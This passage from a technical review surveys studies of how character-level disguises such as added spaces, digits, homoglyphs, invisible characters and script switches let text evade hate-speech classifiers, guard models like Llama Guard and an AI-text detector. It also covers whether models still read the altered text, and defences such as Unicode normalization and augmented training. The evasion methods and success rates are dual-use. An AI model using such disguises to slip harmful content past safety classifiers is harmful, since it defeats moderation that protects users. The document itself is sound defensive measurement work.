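The sets are also small. With 173 sentences, a recall of 74.0% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points in either direction if the sentences were independent. The real margin is probably wider, because many of the sentences come from templates that repeat one sentence with seven different groups. The gap between Perspective's recall on added spaces and on digits is too small to show which change lowers it more.

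Later papers have handled HateCheck's five spelling tests differently. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used a language model to write new sentences for the other tests but left out the spelling tests because spelling changes are not specific to hate speech. A provider who moves to this newer suite therefore needs a separate spelling test. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) kept the five tests but merged them into one class, which hides any difference between the effects of a swapped letter and an added space.

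A developer could instead train on HateCheck itself. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found that the improvements carried over mostly to tests of the same class, while performance on other hate speech data declined. They concluded that the procedure overfitted to HateCheck. A high score on a suite is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier trained on that suite handles spellings it does not contain.

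### Other languages in Latin script

For the multilingual version, native speakers adapted the English sentences to each language instead of translating them word for word. Röttger and colleagues then tested a model they had trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Eight of the ten languages have all five spelling tests, and the hardest change varied among them. It was added spaces in Dutch, Polish and Portuguese, missing letters in French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and missing spaces in German, though by a narrow margin. Replacing letters with digits, the hardest change for Perspective in English, was not the hardest in any of the eight. The model caught 94.7% of such sentences in Dutch and 95.2% in French.

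Added spaces produced the widest range of recall, from 58.0% in Polish to 89.7% in Hindi. Part of this difference arose because the model flagged Hindi much more often in general, including harmless sentences. It correctly passed only 49.3% of neutral Hindi sentences that mentioned a protected group, compared with 88.6% in Polish. A classifier that flags about half of neutral mentions of a group will also catch many altered hateful ones, whether or not it recognises the disguised word, so high recall in Hindi isn't enough to establish that the model handles added spaces well.

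Other evidence supports the poor result for added spaces in Polish. For example, *Baszta* (2026) reports a score of 0.41 for its own classifier on the same kind of test.

PL-Guard consists of Polish text, mostly answers written by language models. Its test set has 900 items, with 50 for each of 14 kinds of hazard and 200 safe ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues made a second version of the test set with random typing errors, dropped accents, and the mistakes that text-recognition software makes on scanned pages. The edits changed about 8% of the characters on average. Dropping accents accounted for much of this, because it removed every accent from each text it was applied to.

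The results are F1 scores. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. A classifier that labelled every PL-Guard item unsafe would score 0.875 for the unsafe class and 0 for the safe class, giving a macro F1 of 0.438. In the table, "tuned" means that the researchers trained the model further on labelled examples.

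| Model | Macro F1, original | Macro F1, altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned on three Polish datasets | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| HerBERT, tuned on PL-Guard data only | 0.927 | 0.913 |

The tuned Llama Guard scored slightly higher than HerBERT on the original texts but almost 0.1 lower on the altered ones. GPT-4.1's score dropped the most, and it dropped even more when the prompt included definitions of the hazards (from 0.827 to 0.506). Macro F1 does not show whether a model missed more unsafe texts or flagged more safe ones, so the drop of 0.253 does not tell us how much recall fell.

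Krasnodębska and colleagues credit HerBERT's result to its specialisation in Polish. This is plausible, but HerBERT also differs from the Llama models in architecture, size and tokenizer, and the test cannot separate the effects of these differences. When the researchers added two sets of machine-translated examples to the training data, one about a quarter larger than their own dataset and one about twenty times as large, HerBERT's score on altered text fell from 0.913 to 0.879, while Llama Guard's rose from 0.782 to 0.814.

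A larger test on a harmless task also found that accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to accuracy on altered text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models sorted 500 user requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests, but with typing errors its accuracy fell by nearly nine times as many points as that of the related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, typing errors lowered accuracy the most. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, removing punctuation had a negligible effect, and writing everything in lower case had no measurable effect.

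Not every visible change causes errors, at least for language models doing this task. Requests to an assistant rarely depend on a single disguised word, so the finding about punctuation may not hold when someone puts a full stop in the middle of an insult.

### How many look-alike letters it takes

Creanga and Dinu studied a classifier that detects AI-written text rather than harmful text. It builds on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and caught every machine-written text in the sample before any alteration. Replacing 5% of the letters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, made it miss 13% of the texts. It missed 32% with 10% of the letters replaced, 40% with 15%, and 41% with either 20% or 30%.

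The average scores suggest a reason for the plateau. They nearly match the share of texts the detector caught: 0.868 and 87% at 5% replacement, 0.682 and 68% at 10%, and 0.590 and 59% at 20%. We would expect this if almost every text scored close to either 1 or 0. Some texts' scores would then drop to near 0 once enough letters changed, while others would stay near 1 however many more the tester replaced. Only the individual scores could confirm this explanation. If it is right, a lower threshold would recover few of the missed texts.

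The 41% plateau comes from one detector, in English, at a threshold of 0.5, so it does not establish a general ceiling. Elsewhere the paper gives an evasion rate of 30% at the same threshold, without explaining the difference. At 0.5, the detector also wrongly labelled 76.3% of formal human-written abstracts as machine-written. When Creanga and Dinu raised the threshold to 0.9999, the false positives disappeared, but the detector caught only 1.2% of unaltered machine text. The 97% evasion rate they report at this threshold therefore has little to do with look-alike letters.

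Hate speech may also produce a different curve, because a toxicity classifier may depend on one insult, as the toy filter depended on "refund". One look-alike letter in the insult could then matter more than fifteen scattered through the text. The detector, by contrast, seemed to draw on features spread across the whole text. When Creanga and Dinu used a program to search for word replacements that would lower its score, the program found none worthwhile in 49 of 50 texts.

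### Chinese: altering the words that decide the label

In SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as moderators on 980 posts. The models chose among four labels: hostile (an attack on a group), abusive (an attack on anyone else), benign, and dependent on context. Across 176,916 comparisons between an original and its altered version, the rate of missed harmful posts was 6.1 percentage points higher for the altered versions than for the originals, and the rate of other posts wrongly flagged was 4.7 points higher.

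| Part of the post altered | Correct decisions kept (%) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Key words only | 77.3 | 4.4 |
| Surrounding text only | 81.6 | 2.1 |
| Both | 68.3 | 8.5 |
| All comparisons | 75.7 | 5.0 |

Changing the key words caused more errors than changing the other words, and a separate analysis showed that the number of altered characters did not explain the difference. But the models also got 18.4% of their previously correct decisions wrong when the key words were intact. Something other than hidden insults must therefore cause much of the instability.

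One likely cause is that many of the posts were borderline, and a slight change anywhere in a borderline post may change the model's decision. Two annotators agreed only modestly on the labels before they settled their differences, with a kappa of 0.333, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The models gave the reference label to only 51.2% of hostile and 29.6% of abusive original posts.

For a moderation service, the rise in missed harmful posts is a better measure than the 24.3% of correct decisions that the models lost. The 24.3% figure counts a change from "hostile" to "abusive" as a loss, even though the model still treats the post as harmful. The rise in missed posts was 12.5 points when both parts of the text changed, about double the overall figure.

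The researchers altered characters in two ways. They either split a character into its visible parts, writing 好 as 女子, or replaced those parts with look-alike symbols from other scripts, such as Japanese katakana. On a smaller set of 157 posts, chosen so that the key words and the surrounding text could be altered to the same extent, the models kept 83.6% of their correct decisions with split characters and 76.2% with look-alikes. When the models received the same texts as pictures, the order reversed, with 78.1% for split characters and 80.7% for look-alikes. A plausible explanation is that a picture preserves the shapes that make the look-alikes readable, while in text the model receives only the symbols' codes.

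Warning the models in the prompt that the text might be disguised helped a little. In the text tests, the warning raised the share of correct decisions kept from 83.6% to 84.6% for separated parts and from 76.2% to 77.6% for foreign look-alikes. In the picture tests, the gains were 1.5 and 1.0 points. Some models gained more than these averages. For two models of the Intern family, the gains were 11.0 and 8.2 points when the whole text was altered, but the two models still kept only 63.0% of correct decisions on foreign look-alikes.

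The choice of model made more difference than the warning did on average. With look-alike characters from other scripts throughout the text and no warning, Intern-S1-Pro kept 43.3% of its correct decisions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 91.5%, so a single figure for "language models" would not describe either one accurately.

### Korean: five classes in one dataset

To build KOTOX, experts in Korean linguistics collected disguised text from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and sorted the patterns into five classes. Lee and colleagues then trained HateBERT, an English model of abusive language, on the altered Korean sentences and measured its error ratio for each class. The ratio was 0.27 for changes that keep the sound, 0.29 for changes that keep the look, 0.29 for switches between scripts, 0.35 for reordered syllables and altered spacing, and 0.36 for inserted symbols and emojis.

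Three features of the test limit what the order shows. First, HateBERT had trained on all five classes, so the ratios show which ones stay hard after training. A classifier without that training might have trouble with different ones. Second, each sentence combines two to four classes, and an error counts towards every class in the sentence, which probably makes the classes look more alike in difficulty than they are. Third, HateBERT was a weak classifier of Korean, with an F1 of 77 out of 100 on the unaltered sentences, so some of the errors would have occurred without the alterations.

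A second result from the same study is easier to interpret because it has a baseline. Before further training, a multilingual toxicity classifier built on the language model XLM-R had an F1 of 79.28 on the original sentences and 56.80 on the altered ones. Training it on ordinary Korean sentences raised its F1 on the original sentences to 95.06 but lowered its F1 on the altered ones to 53.66. A provider that tested only on unaltered text would have seen a large improvement and missed the slight decline on disguised text.

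### Why the order of the classes changes

Some changes are possible only in some scripts. Mandarin words have no letters to swap, so Röttger and colleagues replaced characters with others that sound the same, split characters into parts, and used Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. Their model caught 89.3%, 87.7% and 76.5% of these, respectively. Switching to Latin letters was also the hardest test for Arabic, where the model caught 60.9%.

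The Hindi test set is entirely in Latin letters, and the model still caught 82.9% of openly dehumanising sentences, so the same switch is not a disguise in Hindi. Whether a form of writing works as evasion depends partly on how much of it was in the classifier's training data, so a class such as "change of script" cannot have one level of difficulty across languages.

A single wrong consonant can also change more of the stored text in Korean than in English. Korean writes each syllable as a block of letters, and computers usually store the block as one character, so one wrong consonant replaces the whole character, whereas in English it leaves the word's other letters unchanged. A Korean reader can still see the separate letters in the block. Lee and colleagues add that Korean readers tolerate irregular spacing and reordered syllables unusually well, so writers can alter a text more before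 it becomes unreadable.

Script explains only part of the variation between languages. The eight languages with identical spelling tests all used Latin letters and the same model, but the hardest change for the model still varied among them. The test sentences, the model's training in each language, and its overall tendency to flag text also differed. With sets of this size, chance may also have determined which change was hardest where results were close.

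### Why the results do not fit in one league table

The headline figures from these tests are not directly comparable. Perspective missed 26% of English sentences with added spaces, but that miss rate has no matched baseline. HateBERT misjudged 29% of Korean sentences with visual changes, but that figure includes errors on harmless sentences and comes from a classifier that had trained on disguised text. On altered Chinese, 12 language models lost 24% of their correct decisions, a figure that includes label changes that would not have let a post through. The detector of AI-written text missed 41% of texts with look-alike letters. Before the letters were changed, it caught every AI-written text in its sample, but it also flagged most formal human writing.

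Studies also name and group alterations differently. HateCheck has a test for "leet speak", which replaces letters with digits. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls the same change homoglyph substitution. Lee and colleagues list HateCheck's alterations under sound-based change, and their "syntactic" class covers both spacing and the order of syllables. Averaging published results by class name would therefore mix different alterations.

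A fair comparison needs the same texts, classifier version and threshold for every kind of change, with one kind applied at a time and a result for the unaltered text. It also needs several amounts of change, since look-alike letters would have seemed a minor problem if testing had stopped at 5%. Kang and colleagues treat each kind of change as a separate domain with its own data, because a detector trained to handle repeated letters may still fail on digits, and training it on digits can then make it worse at handling repeated letters.

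## Experiments on whether language models still understand altered text

When a classifier misses an altered message, the harm depends on whether the recipient can still understand it. People and language models cope with different alterations. A zero-width space inside "garden" is invisible to a person reading a screen, but it adds tokens to a model's input. Anyone who claims that an altered text "remains readable" must therefore specify whether the reader is a person or a model.

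### What scrambling costs human readers

A widely shared internet text claimed, in scrambled spelling, that the order of the letters inside a word hardly matters. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested this claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* by tracking the eye movements of thirty students as they read 80 sentences. About 40% of the words contained swapped letters.

| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
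|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, though half said they hadn't understood a few words. Replacing letters slows readers much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced some of the letters inside a word ("pncblem") and quadrupled when dissimilar ones replaced the first letters ("fyoblem"). The similar letters were only roughly alike, so the result does not apply to a Cyrillic a, which looks the same as the Latin letter in most fonts.

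Swapped letters have an advantage over replaced ones for dyslexic children as well as fluent readers. Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2024) found this in *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, an experiment on the letters that readers take in just before their eyes reach a word.

Still, no simple rule guarantees that people can read a scrambled word. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, gives the example "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". Every word keeps its first and last letters, as the internet text required, but the phrase is much harder to read than that text. A tester who generates altered texts by rule has to check them with readers.

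Scrambled English stays readable partly because few words become identical when their inner letters change places. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) put the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus into alphabetical order, which turns both "form" and "from" into "form". Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words ended up identical to another word, but some of these are very common. Their average frequency implies about 2.5 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. When the researchers blanked out such words and had BERT choose between the candidates, it chose correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The rest of each sentence was spelled normally, so accuracy would probably be lower for a message scrambled throughout.

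### The same text in unusual tokens

A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the tokens by changing only how the text was split into them. They gave three instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to answer requests, the questions from 20 benchmarks. Each question came in the normal segmentation, in a random one with shorter tokens, and with one token per character. The table gives the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

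| Model | Random segmentation (%) | One token per character (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

These figures are high for models that had not trained on such token sequences. The model with the best normal scores also kept the largest share of them. But the percentages overstate how well the weaker models did, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with single-character tokens. It kept 43% of its score but was only about 11 points above guessing.

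Base models, which have learned only to continue a text, gave garbled replies to requests in single-character tokens, but some of the replies still fitted the request. At most 32% of the words in the replies were on a list of 10,000 common English words. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, the model produced a badly misspelt remark about enjoying guests at home.

Zheng and colleagues then separated recognition from writing with two small tasks, which they gave to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the model had to repeat an unusually segmented word, correcting any typing errors. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned model 92.0%. In the second, the model had to pick the misspelt word from a pair in which only the correctly spelt word was unusually segmented. The base model scored 48.2% and the tuned model 55.8%, both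 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The results suggest that both versions recognise the words but treat the unusual segmentation as a spelling mistake. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it keeps making the apparent mistakes until its output becomes nonsense. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write its answer as a separate text in ordinary spelling.

A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers tuned a small Llama model without any markers between request and answer, the share of common words in its replies was 7%, compared with 79% with the markers. Labelling the two parts "Question" and "Answer" was enough to preserve the model's ability to handle altered text.

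Garbled output is therefore poor evidence that a model failed to understand its input. A tester who judged by fluency alone would have greatly underestimated the base model's comprehension. But repeating a single word is easy, and doing so doesn't prove that the model could follow a whole paragraph.

### Text with real spelling changes

In 2023, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4, now long superseded, could restore even heavily scrambled words. Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, looked for the mechanism in three Llama models. They scrambled the inner letters of long words and measured how closely the model's internal vector for each scrambled word matched its vector for the intact one. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The score was almost 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but it reached only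 about 0.5 when all of them were.

Removing the rest of the sentence made little difference to how well the vectors matched. Chenxi Wang and colleagues conclude that these models rebuild a word mainly from its letters, whereas people turn to the context when the letters are not enough. Matching vectors are only indirect evidence of understanding, so tests that require an answer are more informative.

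In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-30B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without a separate reasoning stage, the model solved 94.1% of the problems normally and 91.4% with one token per character. It solved 43.4% when the researchers filled the text with invisible characters, which a person reading on screen would not notice. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra characters, not from splitting words.

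Results depended heavily on both the model and the prompt. DeepSeek-Reasoner fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with the same alteration, and larger models within a family were generally less affected. An instruction to remove the extra characters raised Qwen3-30B's score from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. A comprehension test that uses one plain prompt can therefore underestimate how well a model could read altered text if the user gave it an instruction or example.

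Ordinary typing errors also reduce accuracy in newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on the same kind of maths problem. The model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Added filler text left it at 84.0%, so the length of the prompt did not cause the drop. People, by contrast, find swapped letters easier than replaced ones. This is only a hint that models and people find different changes hard, because the two alterations may not have affected the same number of letters.

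Results from one model or language may not hold for others. *LANTERN* (2026) found that the effect of typing errors depended on both the model and the questions. Some small Gemma models scored higher on one benchmark with errors in the text than without them. In Korean, one wrong keystroke can change a whole syllable block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that increasing model size alone did not solve this problem.

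People can also read some altered text that models cannot. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alike characters but miss some that people read easily. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports a similar gap between people and models for distorted words in pictures.

Most of the model tests use maths or exam questions, so they are probably too strict a measure of whether a harmful message is still understandable. One misread number can make the answer to a maths problem wrong, but a reader may understand an insult or a threat from two or three words.

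### Bangla insults and an apparent gain in safety

Habib, Habib and colleagues (*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, 2026) tested whether five models understood harmful language by asking them to explain 53 Bangla insults and their English equivalents. In the prompt, a fictional student asked the meaning of a word that someone had called him. Annotators recorded whether each answer explained the insult correctly and whether it repeated the insult. The researchers then repeated the test with the question in Latin letters, and again with spaces inside the insult.

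| Form of the insult | Explained correctly (%) | Repeated in the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla, normal script | 89.06 | 92.83 |
| Bangla, Latin letters | 83.77 | 95.47 |
| Bangla, added spaces | 76.23 | 68.68 |
| English, normal spelling | 96.98 | 92.83 |
| English, added spaces | 87.55 | 45.28 |

Each row covers 265 answers. In Bangla, the models gave 14 fewer correct explanations when the text used Latin letters and 34 fewer (a drop of 12.83 percentage points) when it had added spaces. They still explained about three quarters of the spaced insults correctly, so a classifier that missed those insults would have let through text that the models mostly understood.

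The effect of Latin letters varied by model, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 17 points higher at understanding the insults in Latin letters than in Bangla script, perhaps because it had trained on more Bangla in Latin letters. DeepSeek's model did equally well with both, and the other three scored 11 to 17 points lower with Latin letters.

The models repeated the Bangla insults much less often when spaces were added, but Habib and colleagues concluded from the answers that the models had failed to read the text. They gave confused or nonsensical replies that did not include the insult. The researchers call this a "containment mirage". A safety test could easily record the drop in repetition as an improvement. For one insult, adding spaces reduced correct explanations to 20% and repetition to zero.

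The English results fit this explanation less well. The models explained 87.55% of the spaced English insults correctly but repeated only 45.28%, so in at least 42% of the answers a model understood the insult and did not repeat it. Failed reading can't account for those cases, and models may simply be less likely to quote an oddly spaced word. Repeating an insult is also not clearly a safety failure when a user has asked what it means.

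All five models were smaller or cheaper, and the researchers did not fully check whether annotators would agree on which explanations were correct, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. But the study gives good reason to record a model's failure to understand altered text separately from refusal, since either can result in no harmful output.

### Testing the classifier and the reader together

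To measure how much harmful text gets past the classifier in usable form, a tester must give the same altered texts to the classifier and the reader and record both results for each text. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 harmful messages, all of which the classifier had flagged in their original spelling.

| | Reader understands | Reader does not understand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 530 | 70 | 600 |
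| Classifier misses | **220 (the real exposure)** | 180 | 400 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The classifier's recall on the altered messages was 60%, and the reader understood 75% of the altered messages. The exposure is the 220 messages (22%) that the classifier missed and the reader understood, so the 40% miss rate is only an upper limit on the exposure.

Separate averages for recall and comprehension are not enough to calculate this number. With the same totals, the exposure could be anywhere from 150 messages, if the classifier missed every message the reader failed to understand, to 400, if the reader understood every message the classifier missed. Multiplying the miss rate by the comprehension rate gives an estimate of 300, which is too high here because heavy alterations often defeated both the classifier and the reader. A provider therefore cannot calculate exposure by taking recall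 from one study and comprehension from another. SinoGlyphBench and KOTOX checked that people could read samples of their altered text, but did not match those checks to the classifiers' misses.

A tester could easily give the same altered text to both the classifier and the reader, for example by using *perturber* (2026), a service that generates typing errors, split words and invisible characters. The reader's task should depend on the altered words, such as explaining the request in the message. The tester should also run the task on the original text. Otherwise, a model that could not do the task even in normal spelling would seem to have been confused by the alteration.

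A service whose messages reach both people and models needs a separate table for each audience. People understand essentially all text containing invisible characters, so their exposure equals the classifier's miss rate. A model may understand much less of that text.

The 180 messages that the classifier missed and the reader did not understand lower recall but do little harm for now. A more capable chat model may understand some of them, which would increase exposure even if the guard model and its recall stayed the same. The provider should therefore repeat the comprehension half of the test whenever it changes the chat model.

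## Trials of defences: what restores detection and at what cost

A provider that wants to catch more altered messages can clean the text before the classifier receives it, train the classifier on altered text, or have a larger model make the decision. Any of these can raise recall just by making the system flag more text of every kind. A trial therefore has to count false positives too, and should record the extra time and money the defence requires.

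### What Unicode normalization repairs

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several codes for what people consider the same letter. Normalization Form KC (NFKC) replaces many of these variants with one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes the process. For example, if "fiancé" is typed with the single character "ﬁ" at the start and an e plus a separate accent character at the end, NFKC changes the start to the two letters "f" and "i" and the end to the single character "é".

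1. Decomposition splits "ﬁ" into f and i. It would split é as well, but here the e and the accent are already separate.
2. Reordering puts the accents on each letter into a fixed sequence. This word has only one accent, so nothing changes.
3. Composition joins the e and the accent into the single character é. It does not restore "ﬁ".

NFKC normalization converts the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting to ordinary ones, so "ｇａｒｄｅｎ" becomes "garden". A tokenizer is more likely to have the ordinary spelling in its vocabulary.

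However, NFKC never changes ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation), so "Refumd", "g4rden" and "g a r d e n" stay as they are. It also keeps a Cyrillic a, because in Unicode that is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin a. Nor does it remove zero-width spaces.

Unicode Technical Standard 39 has a separate mapping for look-alikes. *Unicode::Confusable*, a library that implements it, converts a word into a "skeleton" in four steps. Given "garden" with a Cyrillic a and a zero-width space, the library first decomposes accented characters, but this word has none. It then removes ignorable characters, including the zero-width space. Next, it looks up each remaining character in a table of look-alikes and replaces the Cyrillic a with a Latin one. Finally, it normalizes the result again, which changes nothing here, and returns the skeleton "garden".

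| Altered text | After NFKC | After NFKC and look-alike mapping |
|---|---|---|
| "ｇａｒｄｅｎ" in wide letters | garden | garden |
| "garden" with a Cyrillic a | no change | garden |
| "garden" with a zero-width space | no change | garden |
| "g a r d e n" | no change | no change |
| "g4rden" | no change | no change |
| "gadren" | no change | no change |
| "flour shop" for "flower shop" | no change | no change |

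Neither method repairs the last four rows, because both work on characters and have no information about words. Every letter in "gadren" and "flour" is an ordinary Latin letter, so repairing them requires a dictionary or a model that uses the rest of the sentence. Joining the letters of "g a r d e n" requires a spacing rule that leaves lists such as "plans A B C" unchanged.

### How normalization can damage legitimate text

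The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For instance, it converts superscript digits to ordinary ones, so "2⁵" becomes "25".

The look-alike mapping can do more harm. Its table covers about 6,565 characters and is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for normalizing text, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by the developer paultendo. One entry replaces m with rn, which looks similar, so the skeleton of "farm" is "farrn". This does no harm when a program compares two user names, because it converts both. But if a classifier received skeletons instead of messages, every ordinary word with an m would be misspelled.

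A provider can write a smaller table that converts only foreign look-alikes into Latin letters, but this still damages other languages. The table would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter), whose three Cyrillic letters look Latin, into the English word "cop". Converting only words that mix alphabets avoids this mistake but leaves words written entirely in look-alikes unchanged.

Removing invisible characters causes a different problem, because some languages need them for correct spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives examples from three languages in which these characters control how neighbouring letters join. A Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner and "names" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the same character, and the name "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala becomes unacceptable when a program removes an invisible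 joiner. The standard covers identifiers, such as web addresses, where a system can restrict the permitted characters, but the Consortium still recommends that systems which aim for natural spelling keep these characters in the contexts that need them. A filter for running text has at least as much reason to keep them.

The order of the two methods also matters. paultendo found 31 characters on which NFKC and the look-alike table disagree. NFKC turns the old long s, "ſ", into s because it is a form of that letter, but the look-alike table maps it to f because of its shape. "ſeed" can therefore become "seed" or "feed", depending on which method runs first. Results may also depend on the Unicode version. Normalized text stays the same in later versions as long as all its characters already had assigned codes, but the data on restricted characters can change. The Consortium has since published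 *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), so a provider should record which version its filter uses.

### A rule-based canonicalizer for Polish

Billennium, the company behind the Polish classifier in *Baszta*, went beyond Unicode's methods by writing rules for particular alterations. Its canonicalizer, a program that restores standard spelling, converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, removes spaces inserted within words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, e-mail addresses and numbers unchanged, and it needs no training.

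The company's staff altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without the canonicalizer. The classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each text for each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Macro F1, the average F1 over the five categories, was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. The flip rates cover 2,600 decisions, five per prompt.

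| Alteration | Macro F1 without rules | Macro F1 with rules | Flip rate without rules (%) | Flip rate with rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Dropped accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
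| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

On average, the alterations lowered macro F1 by about nine points, and the rules recovered 6.9 of them. The rules also reduced the number of changed decisions from about 226 to 78 per alteration. They were much less effective on heavily combined alterations, preventing only a little over a third of the changed decisions. A rule can fail because another alteration in the same word hides the pattern it matches.

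By design, the canonicalizer does not restore dropped accents. "Sad" is Polish for "orchard" and "sąd" for "court", so a program that finds "sad" can't tell from the word alone whether an accent is missing. The classifier also lost only one point when accents were missing.

The flip rates are probably more reliable than the F1 scores. Only four of the 520 prompts counted as vulgar, yet that category makes up a fifth of macro F1, so one or two decisions can shift the average noticeably.

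A more serious gap is that every prompt in the test set belongs to at least one harmful category, so the trial could not measure how often the rules turn a harmless text into one that the classifier flags. Writing "b4" for "before" or stretching a word for emphasis also triggers the rules, so a provider would need to test them on ordinary messages before deployment.

### What a lower threshold costs

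The macro F1 of 0.496 on unaltered prompts is partly a result of the thresholds. When Billennium chose them on the harmful prompts alone, the classifier scored 0.700 but flagged every safe text in a separate set as crime. Choosing them on a mixture of safe and harmful texts lowered the false positive rate to 5.5%, but also lowered macro F1 on the prompts to 0.496.

A provider could therefore make almost any classifier appear to resist alterations by lowering its threshold and testing it only on harmful texts. The false positive rate also varies with the kind of harmless text. At the thresholds that flagged 5.5% of safe texts, the classifier flagged 85.5% of a set of posts that moderators of a Polish social site had not banned. Many of those posts contained profanity, which the classifier had learned to flag even though the moderators allowed it.

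### Training on altered text

A classifier can also learn altered spellings from examples. During training, a program randomly changes some of the texts but keeps their labels, so the model learns to treat "g4rden" and "garden" the same way. Billennium did this with dropped accents, digits in place of letters, typing errors and look-alike characters.

Training on altered examples did little harm to performance on unaltered text. On unaltered validation texts similar to the training data, macro F1 was 0.898 without altered examples, 0.900 with them and 0.896 with stronger alterations. The score for self-harm fell from 0.852 to 0.835 when the developers added altered examples, though they also rebalanced the data between these two versions. On the harder set of 520 unaltered prompts, training on altered examples raised the score of the Polish model HerBERT from 0.601 to 0.611 and that of the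 multilingual XLM-RoBERTa from 0.158 to 0.211, but lowered that of a Polish RoBERTa model from 0.282 to 0.269.

The table of six alterations hints at the benefit on altered text. Without the canonicalizer, the three alterations used in training changed between 2.6% and 7.1% of decisions, while added spaces and repeated letters, which were not used in training, changed 10.0% and 14.6%. Training may explain the difference, but these two alterations may also be harder for the classifier or may have changed more of each text. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to train two otherwise identical classifiers, one with altered examples and one without, and run both on the same altered texts.

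Kang and colleagues found earlier that training on digits can make a detector worse at repeated letters, which is a reason to test each class again after such training. Test texts must also stay out of the training data. Billennium found that its training pool contained 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard's test set and 765 of the 900 altered versions. The classifier's score on PL-Guard did not drop when the spelling changed, but the company attributed this to memorisation and excluded the result from its claims.

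### Random segmentation during training

Another kind of training keeps the spelling of each word but varies how the tokenizer splits it. "Refund" might reach the model as one token in the first pass through the data and as "re" and "fund" in the next. The correct label stays the same, so the model learns to recognise the word from its fragments.

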